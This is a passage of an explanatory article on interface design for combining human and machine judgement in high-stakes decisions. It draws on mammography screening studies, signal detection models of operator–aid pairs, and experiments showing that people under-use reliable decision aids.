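# Interface design for combining human and machine judgement in high-stakes decisions

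## Two sources of information and one decision

Many high-stakes decisions draw on two judgements of the same situation, one from a person and one from an automated system. A pilot has the view from the window and a warning computer, a plant engineer has years of experience and sensor readings, and a doctor has the patient and a diagnostic program. The person and the system each have information the other lacks, and both make mistakes. The interface between them consists of displays, alarms and controls, and the order in which these present information to the person. Designing it is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early research came from aviation and process plants, and some of the largest studies now come from medical imaging.

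### One mammogram, two judgements

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve sites could also use a commercial program, Vara MG. The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the program.

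The program scores each examination from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness and uses the scores to produce two signals. About 60% of examinations score as clearly harmless and are tagged "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opens them. For the roughly 1.5% that score very high, the radiologist sees no signal at first, reads the images unaided and enters a verdict. An alert appears only if that verdict is "unsuspicious". It marks the suspect region on the image and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. In the study, this feature is called the safety net.

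The radiologist here is the *operator*, the person who uses the machine's output and makes or approves the decision. The program is the *aid*, an automated system that gives the operator an alarm, estimate, diagnosis or recommendation. The tags, alerts and marked regions that appear on the screen from case to case form a *machine data stream*, as do the pressures and temperatures displayed in a control room.

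Combining the two judgements into one decision takes three operations. To *orient* is to find out what the other party is reporting and what the report covers. The radiologist has to understand that "normal" refers to the whole examination and an alert to one region, and that an untagged entry in the worklist may be either a case the program cannot classify with confidence or one it scores as highly suspicious. To *compare* is to see where the two reports agree or differ. The safety net does much of this for the radiologist, since it appears only when the program gives a high score to an examination the radiologist has called "unsuspicious". To *fuse* is to weigh both reports into one judgement. The software leaves this to the radiologist, who looks again and decides.

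When the decision is yes or no, combining the human's and the machine's judgements has to end on one party's answer. When the answer is a number or one of several diagnoses, the pair can reach one that neither proposed at the start. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) distinguish choosing between two finished answers from the broader activity of exchanging information until a new one emerges.

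The program can compare its score with the radiologist's reading only because the viewer records that reading while the case is still open. In the control group, whose radiologists used other viewing software, 3,140 examinations also scored above the alert threshold, but no alert appeared. The comparison is one-sided. Eisemann and colleagues describe no corresponding alert for a radiologist who finds something suspicious in an examination tagged "normal", although 8,032 such examinations in the AI group went on to the consensus conference and 20 led to a cancer diagnosis.

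Software can easily use a one-word verdict, but a half-formed doubt about one corner of an image is harder to use, and impossible if the interface gives the person no way to enter it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the match between one party's output and the other's input among the things a designer has to settle.

### Relying too much, relying too little

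*Reliance* means letting the aid's output shape one's decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

*Over-reliance* is relying on an output that is wrong, as when a radiologist passes an image with a tumour in it because of the "normal" tag. *Under-reliance* is ignoring an output that is right, such as an alert over a real cancer. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called these "misuse" and "disuse". Both can be hard to count. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected it in the other 1,156. Finding out how many of those rejections were under-reliance rather than good judgement means waiting two or three years to see which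 cancers come to light.

People rely on alarms in two ways. *Alarm compliance* is looking at a case again because an alert has appeared. *Reliance on silence* is closing a case without a second look because no alert followed.

*Automation bias* is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing something the aid failed to report, despite available information to the contrary. In the example above, the tumour was on the radiologist's screen. Eisemann and colleagues argue that delaying the alert until after the first reading limits this bias. They also suggest that the bias may be useful with the "normal" tag, because a radiologist who relies on the tag will recall fewer healthy women. This reliance does harm when the tag is wrong.

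*Complacency* is checking an automated process less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the program had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert. This difference alone does not show complacency, since a shorter look is sensible if tagged examinations almost never contain a tumour. But the study's raw counts give some reason for concern. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (about 13 per 100,000), while the control group found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the program had also classed as normal (about 23 per 100,000). Less thorough reading could explain the gap, but so could chance, given so few cancers, or the fact that radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination.

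Some radiologists used the program's viewer to read its separate list of "normal" cases quickly, then switched to their old software for everything else. The old software could enlarge all four images together, which the new viewer could not do for part of the study, and marks made in different viewers did not display well side by side at the consensus conference. So these radiologists did not use the aid on the very cases where its alert might have helped, apparently for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. A change in where operators look and what they check, when caused by automation, is called *re-orientation*. The term includes the work of regaining an understanding of the situation when a machine hands control back.

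Two further terms describe success. Let *L* stand for the average cost of errors over a set of cases. Then

- *augmentation* means L(pair) < L(human);
- *synergy* means L(pair) < min{L(human), L(machine)}.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where the pair beats the unaided human, from synergy, where it beats both the human and the machine working alone. Augmentation is a useful result if law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Otherwise the pair has to achieve synergy, because an organisation could use whichever party is better alone. PRAIM provides evidence about augmentation. After statistical adjustment, screening with the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls did not rise. PRAIM provides no evidence about synergy because the program did not decide alone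 in any group.

Synergy, which Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity, is also a limited measure. Nobody can compute it until the true answers are known, so it can't guide the operator on the case at hand. Two poor judges can also achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. How much a pair can gain depends on each party's *sensitivity* (how well it tells a real event from its absence), each party's *criterion* (how much evidence it requires before a yes), and whether their errors are *correlated*. If dense tissue hides the same tumours from both the radiologist and the program, combining their judgements recovers none of those tumours.

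### Who judges first

In a machine-first arrangement, the operator sees the aid's output before forming a view, as with the "normal" tag. People decide faster and feel more confident this way, according to the review of such workflows in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). In a human-first arrangement, such as the safety net, the operator must commit to a provisional answer before seeing the aid's. According to the same review, this order reduces over-reliance on wrong recommendations.

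People who make their own judgement before seeing a machine's may still defer to the machine without re-examining the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and then saw a program's assessment. Some changed their grade because the program had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, others because they trusted the program more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the program was the main reason.

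Designers can also keep the two judgements apart until both are complete, so that neither influences the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the radiologists could not see the program's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference, even if no radiologist had flagged it. A group, rather than a single reader, then combined the two judgements.

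Lastly, the machine can sort the cases and pass only some of them to people, or vary how many people read each one. If nobody reads a case, the machine's judgement is the only one, and no interface can reveal a disagreement. The program in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave those radiologists decision support. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a more drastic version for Germany, in which radiologists would not read any case the program tagged "normal". Modelled detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls fell by 15%, but the 20 cancers that radiologists had found in cases tagged "normal" would have gone undetected.

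### What the machine takes over and what it leaves

Besides the order of judgements, the designer chooses how much of the work to automate. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

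A mammography program's score belongs to the second stage, analysis. When the software turns that score into a "normal" tag or a prompt to reconsider, it moves to the third stage, because it is proposing a verdict. If it closed the case without anyone reading the mammogram, it would reach the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and simulator studies have since tested how the effects vary with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The scheme is still useful for specifying what a machine does, whether or not it predicts how people will respond.

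In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced process controller brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After months of watching, the expert may have become a novice again, and gets the controls back just when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. An operator who has to step in within seconds also has no time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants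 by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, Bainbridge writes that the person who has to judge whether they are acceptable has "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most spending on operator training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

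Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also argues that if the operator has to check a computer's decisions, the computer must reach them by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Designers now discuss such requirements under the term *transparency*, which means how far a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Bainbridge also worries that operators might learn little about the plant from a display so clear that it needs no thought.

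*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies and on examples from process plants and flight decks, and it reports no experiment of its own. The problem it describes of catching up with a moving process hardly arises in mammogram screening, because the image does not change while the radiologist thinks. Its points about watching and lost practice still apply in medicine. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review, warns that greater autonomy can mean less hands-on work and more supervision, and that a system may improve the detection of growths while weakening the doctor's unaided vigilance.

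### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show how much two imperfect judges could gain from each other under stated assumptions, but not whether real people meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can change one feature of a display and hold the rest constant, but often under unusual conditions. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists mammograms half of which came from women with cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in PRAIM. Simulators let researchers put trained operators through emergencies that nobody could stage for real, though the participants know that no one will be hurt. Trials and observation of systems in use show what happens to actual decisions and reveal problems that stored data don't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*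 reports that when British screening sites ran Google's mammography program on live cases, the data had shifted enough that the program's thresholds needed resetting. Random assignment also matters. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) observe that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, which is the pattern that hidden differences between the groups would produce. Accident investigations can trace minute by minute how a person and a display failed together, but they don't show how often the same pairing works. Pooled analyses average the results of many experiments and are limited by how those experiments were designed. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments that measured the human alone, the machine alone and the pair, which leaves out any task that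 neither can do without the other.

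## Formal models of combining two imperfect judgements

Most formal models of a human working with an aid start from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and describes yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence mathematically. For example, a control-room operator may have to decide several times a shift whether a pump is failing. The operator combines vibration, heat and sound into a single impression of trouble. Failing pumps usually give a stronger impression than healthy ones, but occasionally a healthy pump looks worse than a failing one. The theory represents this as two overlapping bell curves on a single scale of evidence, one for healthy pumps and one for failing ones. The operator chooses a point on the scale, called the criterion, and answers yes whenever the evidence is above it.

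### Hits, false alarms and d′

The *hit rate* is the share of failing pumps that get a yes. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy pumps that get a yes. Neither means much without the other, since an operator who always answers yes has a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. An operator who catches 84% of failing pumps and raises a false alarm on 16% of healthy ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2, which means the centres of the two curves lie two standard deviations apart. An operator with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance.

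A more cautious operator might catch only 50% of failing pumps, with false alarms on just 2.3% of healthy ones. That gives 0 − (−2) = 2 again. The two operators are equally good at telling the pumps apart and differ only in how much evidence they need before saying yes. A common measure of the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is 0 for the first operator and +1 for the cautious one.

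Where the criterion ought to sit depends on how common failures are and what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability of a failure and U the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The operator should answer yes when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a failing pump as from a healthy one, where

β = U × (1 − p)/p

If half the pumps are failing and both errors cost the same, β is 1 and the criterion belongs midway between the curves.

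### An operator at 2 and an aid at 3

Suppose this operator now has an aid that is right about 93% of the time on both failing and healthy pumps, which gives it a d′ of 3. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares several rules for combining two such judgements into one answer. The table applies these rules to the example, assuming that half the pumps are failing, that neither the operator nor the aid leans towards yes or no, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

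| How the pair decides | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| Coin flip whenever the two disagree | 2.4 | 88.7% |
| Operator follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.9 | 92.7% |
| Always follow the aid | 3.0 | 93.3% |
| Operator shifts the criterion after the aid's yes or no | 3.3 | 94.9% |
| Average of both parties' evidence, equal weights | 3.5 | 96.1% |
| Average of both parties' evidence, weights in proportion to d′ | 3.6 | 96.4% |

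The last row shows the best the pair can do. Each party reports how strong its evidence is, the more sensitive party's report gets more weight, and the pair's sensitivity is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. The pair errs on 3.6% of pumps, compared with 6.7% for the aid alone, so adding the human, who is the weaker judge, removes nearly half of the aid's errors. The coin flip raises the error rate to 11.3%.

Weighting both parties equally gives (2 + 3)/√2 ≈ 3.5, so the exact weights hardly matter here. They matter more when the two d′ values are far apart. If the operator's d′ were 1, equal weights would give 2.8, which is worse than the aid alone, while weights proportional to d′ would give 3.2.

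A person who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, because it is right 93% of the time, does slightly worse than one who always follows it. Bartlett and McCarley include this rule because people often match probabilities this way when they gamble on uncertain outcomes. In their tests with a 93%-reliable aid, people performed most like the two least efficient of the seven models.

Another simple rule treats the pump as failing if either party answers yes. The pair then catches 98.9% of failing pumps but raises false alarms on 21.5% of healthy ones. The rule's d′ is 3.1, a little better than the aid's, yet it gives correct answers on only 88.7% of pumps, the same as the coin flip. It is so biased towards yes that its percentage of correct answers doesn't reflect its sensitivity. The rule might well suit a plant where a missed failure costs far more than an unnecessary inspection.

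The pair can reach the ceiling only if the aid displays the strength of its evidence, rather than a bare yes or no, and the operator has some idea of how sensitive each party is. The arithmetic also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, has the same spread whether or not the event is present, and is independent between sources, and that the combination is a weighted sum. Jones (2016) lists these assumptions for models of this family in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* and warns that they are rarely strictly correct. He also shows that quite different strategies can predict nearly the same sensitivity, as with the 3.5 and 3.6 in the table. An experimenter who measures only the pair's d′ may therefore be unable to tell how the operator used the aid.

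### Errors the two parties share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because the operator and the aid often look at the same sensors. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, gives the extreme case of two engine gauges that always show the same reading. The second gauge tells the crew nothing. Between that and full independence, Hays uses a formula that Sorkin and Dai derived in 1994 for an ideally efficient group of any size. For two members with sensitivities a and b it reduces to

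d′² = (a² + b² − 2ρab)/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two parties' evidence among pumps in the same true state. With ρ = 0 this is the 3.6 of the table. With ρ = 0.5 the pair reaches only about 3.06, and with ρ = 2/3 it reaches exactly 3.0, so the operator adds nothing to the aid. The gain always vanishes when ρ equals the weaker party's d′ divided by the stronger's. Above that point the formula rises again, but only because an ideal combiner would subtract the weaker party's evidence, using it to estimate the noise that both share. It is hard to imagine an operator doing this with their own impression of a pump.

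The formula implies that a less accurate aid can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the operator's. An aid with a d′ of 2.5 and errors independent of the operator's would bring the pair's d′ to 3.2, while the more accurate aid, with a d′ of 3 and a correlation of 0.5, would bring it to 3.06.

These figures still assume that the operator knows about the overlap and allows for it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study operators who don't. Their example is a physician who doesn't realise that a program's recommendation already reflects certain test results, and so counts them twice. They call this correlation neglect. The aid's benefit is then the value of the information it adds to the human's own, minus a penalty for misusing it.

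Suppose the operator in the worked example makes the same mistake, using the weights that would be ideal for independent evidence, 2 for their own and 3 for the aid's, when the true correlation is 0.5. The pair's d′ is then 2.98, just below that of the aid alone. If the aid were weak, with a d′ of 1, the same error would lower the pair's d′ to 1.89, and the operator would do better alone.

In the model of Amin and colleagues, the effect of improving an aid depends on how much of its information the human already has. With little overlap, even a weak aid helps the human, and the pair makes the best decisions until the aid is so good that the human's misuse of it does more harm than the human's information does good. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes the human worse, and the pair is worth using only once the aid is stronger. With heavy overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from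 the human alone to the aid alone. In each case the aid alone eventually performs best, but this follows partly from the assumption that people never learn to discount evidence they have already counted. A display could help them do so by showing which sensors, tests or records went into the aid's output. An operator who sees that the output includes the vibration reading can ask what other evidence points to a failure.

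### How far an alarm should move the operator

Many aids give only a yes or a no. The usual account of how a person should use one is the *contingent criterion* model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The aid reports first, and the operator then examines the evidence, needing less of it to conclude that there is a failure after a yes and more after a no. The size of the change depends on the aid's predictive value, meaning how often its yes, or its no, is right. If q is the probability of a failure given what the aid reported, the operator's new criterion is β = U × (1 − q)/q.

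In the example, a yes from the aid is right 93% of the time, so β falls from 1 to about 0.07. The operator should agree with the aid unless their own evidence favours a healthy pump by about 14 to 1. After a no, they should agree unless it favours a failing pump by the same margin. An operator who does this perfectly might alarm a supervisor. After the aid's yes, they answer yes to 99% of failing pumps but also to 62% of healthy ones. After its no, they catch 38% of the failures the aid missed. Over all pumps, however, the operator and aid together have 94.9% hits and 5.1% false alarms, a d′ of about 3.27.

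Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a quick approximation for the best a pair can do with a yes-or-no aid, √(a² + b² − 0.3ab), which comes to 3.35 here. Both figures are well below 3.6 because the aid's evidence is reduced to one word.

They also show that the right distance between the operator's two criteria, measured as the difference in the logarithm of β, depends only on the quality of the aid, not on the operator's skill or how bad each kind of error is. A designer can therefore calculate how far an alarm should move the operator's criterion without knowing who the operator will be.

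People who shift too little lose much of the benefit. If the operator in the example shifts by half the ideal amount, the pair's d′ drops to 2.95 and the plant would do better with the aid alone. If the operator shifts by twice the ideal amount, the pair still reaches 3.05. Too much trust does less harm here because the aid is the better judge, so the pair only falls towards the aid's own level. With a weak aid, an operator who distrusts it loses almost nothing, but one who trusts it too much can do worse than they would unaided. Meyer and Kuchar find that the pair outperforms its better member only within a narrow range of trust, and that the gain is largest and the danger smallest when the human and the aid are about equally sensitive.

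Their calculation assumes that the human's and the aid's evidence is uncorrelated, that events occur independently over time, and that the alarm changes neither the evidence nor the consequences of a mistake. The last assumption looks doubtful in practice. An alarm may make an operator examine the gauges more carefully, which raises sensitivity as well as moving the criterion. And an operator who wrongly overrides an alarm may face a harder inquiry than one who missed the same fault when no alarm sounded, which gives operators a personal reason to agree with the alarm.

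Judging by the model, a display that shows separately how often a yes is right and how often a no is right is more useful than one that shows "93% accurate". The two figures happen to be the same when there are equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps, but they are very far apart in most real systems.

### When the event is rare

Suppose a fault occurs on 1 occasion in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 5% of normal occasions. Its d′ is about 4, so it is a better detector than the aid in the pump example. Over 100,000 occasions there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds on 4,995 of the 99,900 normal occasions, so only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are real. By contrast, only one of the 94,906 silent occasions has a fault.

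An operator who learns from experience that alarms of this kind are almost always false is reading the evidence correctly. Under the contingent criterion model, they should even reject most of the true alarms if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. In that case β was 999 before the alarm and is still about 50 after it, and an operator with a d′ of 2 who applied that criterion would confirm only 17% of true alarms. In a cockpit or a reactor, however, a miss may be thousands of times worse than a needless check. If it is 1,000 times worse, β after the alarm falls to 0.05 and the operator should usually act, even though 98% of the alarms are still false. Whether it is reasonable to ignore the alarm therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the alarm does not display.

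A designer can make the alarm more believable by raising its threshold. If the same detector sounded on only 0.1% of normal occasions, about 45% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 19% of faults instead of 1%. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated evidence. They found that designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, and that this threshold does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. The best threshold depends on how the operator monitors, which depends on how busy they are. An operator with time to check every alarm can make good use of a sensitive one, but an operator who is also flying the aircraft may check none of them properly.

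### Why no fixed rule is always safe

All the rules so far work under stated conditions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no rule works under all conditions, even if both parties give honest probabilities. They assume each party is *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases to which it gives a 90% chance, 90% turn out to be real. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party, except where the other is completely certain.

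Fifteen invented pumps are enough to show the problem.

| Pumps | True state | Operator's estimate | Aid's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | failing | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | healthy | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | failing | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | healthy | 40% | 40% |

Suppose an operator and a decision aid each estimate the probability that each of 15 pumps is failing, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives ten pumps a 90% estimate, and nine of those are failing. Each gives the other five a 40% estimate, and two of those are failing. If each calls a pump failing when its estimate is above 50%, each gets 12 of the 15 right. They disagree about two pumps, both healthy, with one party at 90% and the other at 40%. Averaging their estimates gives 65% for both pumps, so the pair calls both failing and gets only 11 right. Following the more confident party leads to the same two errors.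 The operator's 90% estimates were accurate across the ten pumps, but the aid disagreed about the one that was healthy, and no one could tell this from the estimates alone.

A rule based only on each party's overall accuracy can't guarantee synergy. If the operator errs on every case that the aid gets wrong, and on some others, then the operator is wrong whenever the two disagree, and no rule for settling disagreements can beat the aid. But the same two accuracy figures could also occur with independent errors, and combining the judgements could then bring a large gain.

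Peng and colleagues point to two things that can make combining judgements work. One is independence, which nobody can guarantee when a human and a program use the same evidence. The other is a record of their joint performance that shows which kinds of case they disagree on and which of them turns out to be right. Calibrated percentages on a screen do not provide that record. A display based on it might report that when this operator and this aid have disagreed about pumps of this type, the aid has been right in 7 cases out of 10.

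The exception for certainty suggests a more modest arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. For example, an aid could block a setting that exceeds the pump's physical limits and otherwise leave the decision alone. The guarantee holds only for real certainty, because even a calibrated 95% confidence can be far too high in the cases where the other party disagrees.

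### Which party corrects the other

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count what happens instead of using bell curves and fixed rules. For each case they record whether the human's first answer, the aid's answer and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible *reliance patterns*. The table shows the counts from two of the seven clinical studies they analyse. In one, radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated aid. In the other, 21 endoscopists used a real aid to diagnose growths in the bowel from video clips.

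| Human's first answer | Aid's answer | Final decision | Knee scans | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

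Suppose for simplicity that people never abandon an answer on which both parties agree. Then only disagreements matter, and the two requirements for synergy become two comparisons:

- The pair beats the aid if people keep a right answer against a wrong aid more often than they keep a wrong answer against a right aid. Campagner and colleagues call this *Human Correction*.
- The pair beats the human if people give up a wrong answer for the aid's right one more often than they give up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. This is *Algorithmic Correction*.

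The bowel study meets both conditions, with 954 against 251 and 827 against 540. Alone, its doctors were right 77% of the time and the aid 73%, and together they were right 80% of the time. The knee study fails the first condition, with 202 against 238. The radiologists improved from 76% to 77% with the aid, but the aid alone scored 80%. If people sometimes abandon an answer that they and the aid both gave, as the bowel study's doctors did 418 times, each margin must also exceed the net loss from doing so. With that adjustment, synergy occurs if and only if both conditions hold, however the evidence is distributed or the errors are correlated.

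Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors were more accurate than the aid before they saw its answer, though in the X-ray study only by 79% to 78%. That study also had the largest gain, to 88%, but it used only 12 images. In the other four studies, the aid was more accurate, Algorithmic Correction held, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that a strong aid can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

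Their counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies without synergy, doctors who were right when the aid was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but doctors who were wrong when the aid was right changed their answer only 16% to 41% of the time. This under-reliance is why they failed the test for Human Correction. The endoscopists in the bowel study gave up right answers much more often, in 36% of the cases where they were right and the aid was wrong. They still achieved synergy because they accepted the aid's correction in 77% of the cases where they needed it. All seven studies asked for the doctor's own answer first, which may have made doctors reluctant to change it.

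The failure of Human Correction also doesn't independently explain why synergy was missing. If people keep their answer whenever the aid agrees with it, the condition is equivalent to saying that the pair outperforms the aid. A more accurate aid also leaves fewer errors to correct, so the condition becomes harder to meet even if people behave exactly as before. Seven studies with different doctors, tasks and aids cannot separate this effect from a change in how people respond to a strong aid.

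The counts are most useful for deciding what to change in a particular interface. If operators often abandon right answers when the aid is wrong, the display might mark the cases where the aid is unreliable. If they mostly keep wrong answers when the aid is right, such warnings could make matters worse, and the display would do better to show the evidence the operator has overlooked. Either diagnosis requires the interface to record the operator's answer before showing the aid's output, and then to record that output and the final decision. It also requires someone to establish the truth later, including for cases where everyone agreed that nothing was wrong.

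## Experiments on how much weight people give a machine's judgement

In most experiments with decision aids, people adjust their judgement towards the aid's, but by less than the aid's accuracy warrants. In other experiments, people follow wrong advice so readily that their accuracy falls sharply. An interface designed to correct one of these problems could easily make the other worse, so it matters whether both findings hold and, if so, under what conditions.

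### Sorting blue dots from orange

In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley gave a total of 113 people an aid with the same sensitivity as the one in the pump example. Participants looked at squares of random blue and orange dots and said which colour was more common. In a blue square each dot had a 52% chance of being blue, so the difference was hard to see. A cover story described the squares as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test, and the instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 93%.

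The aid's answer appeared for one second before each square. In the first and third experiments it was a colour with a number for the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and in the second it was only a colour. After 100 practice trials, each participant judged 100 squares alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

If orange counts as the event to detect, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 82% alone and 90% with the aid, while their false-alarm rate fell from 14% to 10%. The other two experiments gave almost the same figures. Over all three, the aid raised d′ by 0.54, which is augmentation. There was no synergy, because participants' d′ was 0.29 below the level they would have reached by leaving every decision to the better judge, which was usually the aid. An ideal weighted average of the two judgements would have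 raised d′ by 1.00 more than the aid did.

Much of the loss came from how participants shifted their criterion. Their average criterion was −0.54 after the aid reported orange, when the best value was −1.19, and 0.60 after it reported blue, when the best value was 1.19. They shifted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The pump operator made the same mistake and so did slightly worse than the aid alone.

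The number beside the colour made no measurable difference, although participants could have used it to follow the aid when it was high and their own eyes when it was low. A value of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of the aid's answer, and a value of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. But the instructions said only that a higher number meant a more reliable answer, so people had to work out the scale from feedback. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they ignored the numbers to save effort. A display that stated the odds in words might do better. The third experiment added points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones, but this brought no clear improvement.

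Two explanations fit the answers about equally well. Everyone may have shifted their criterion too little, or each person may have deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, with some people almost never deferring and others almost always. People who shift their criterion override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, which is sensible, whereas people who defer at a fixed rate override it just as often when they are guessing. Bartlett and McCarley favour the criterion explanation because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

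People fall further short of ideal use as the aid improves. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), the aid was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's performance, yet people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid. This is because, by the formula for an ideal pair, perfect use of a 60% aid raises an operator's d′ only from 2 to 2.06, so an operator who ignores it loses almost nothing. Perfect use of a 96% aid raises d′ to about 4.0, so an operator equally reluctant to use it falls much further short.

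*Leaving money on the table* (2026) repeated the comparison with 127 people and varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Operators most need to rely on the aid in these conditions, but people did not increase their reliance enough.

The pattern seen with coloured dots also appears in face matching. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two images showed the same person. Participants helped by a facial recognition system did worse than the system alone, and their results were closest to those of the least efficient models.

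### Radiologists with a program's prediction

Professionals may do better, since they know their task and have some idea how good they are at it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw the X-rays alone or with the predictions of a program called CheXpert, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program used. For each possible finding, the radiologist set a slider to its probability and said whether to treat or follow up.

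Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the program and then with it. These repeat readings let the researchers compare one radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without a prediction.

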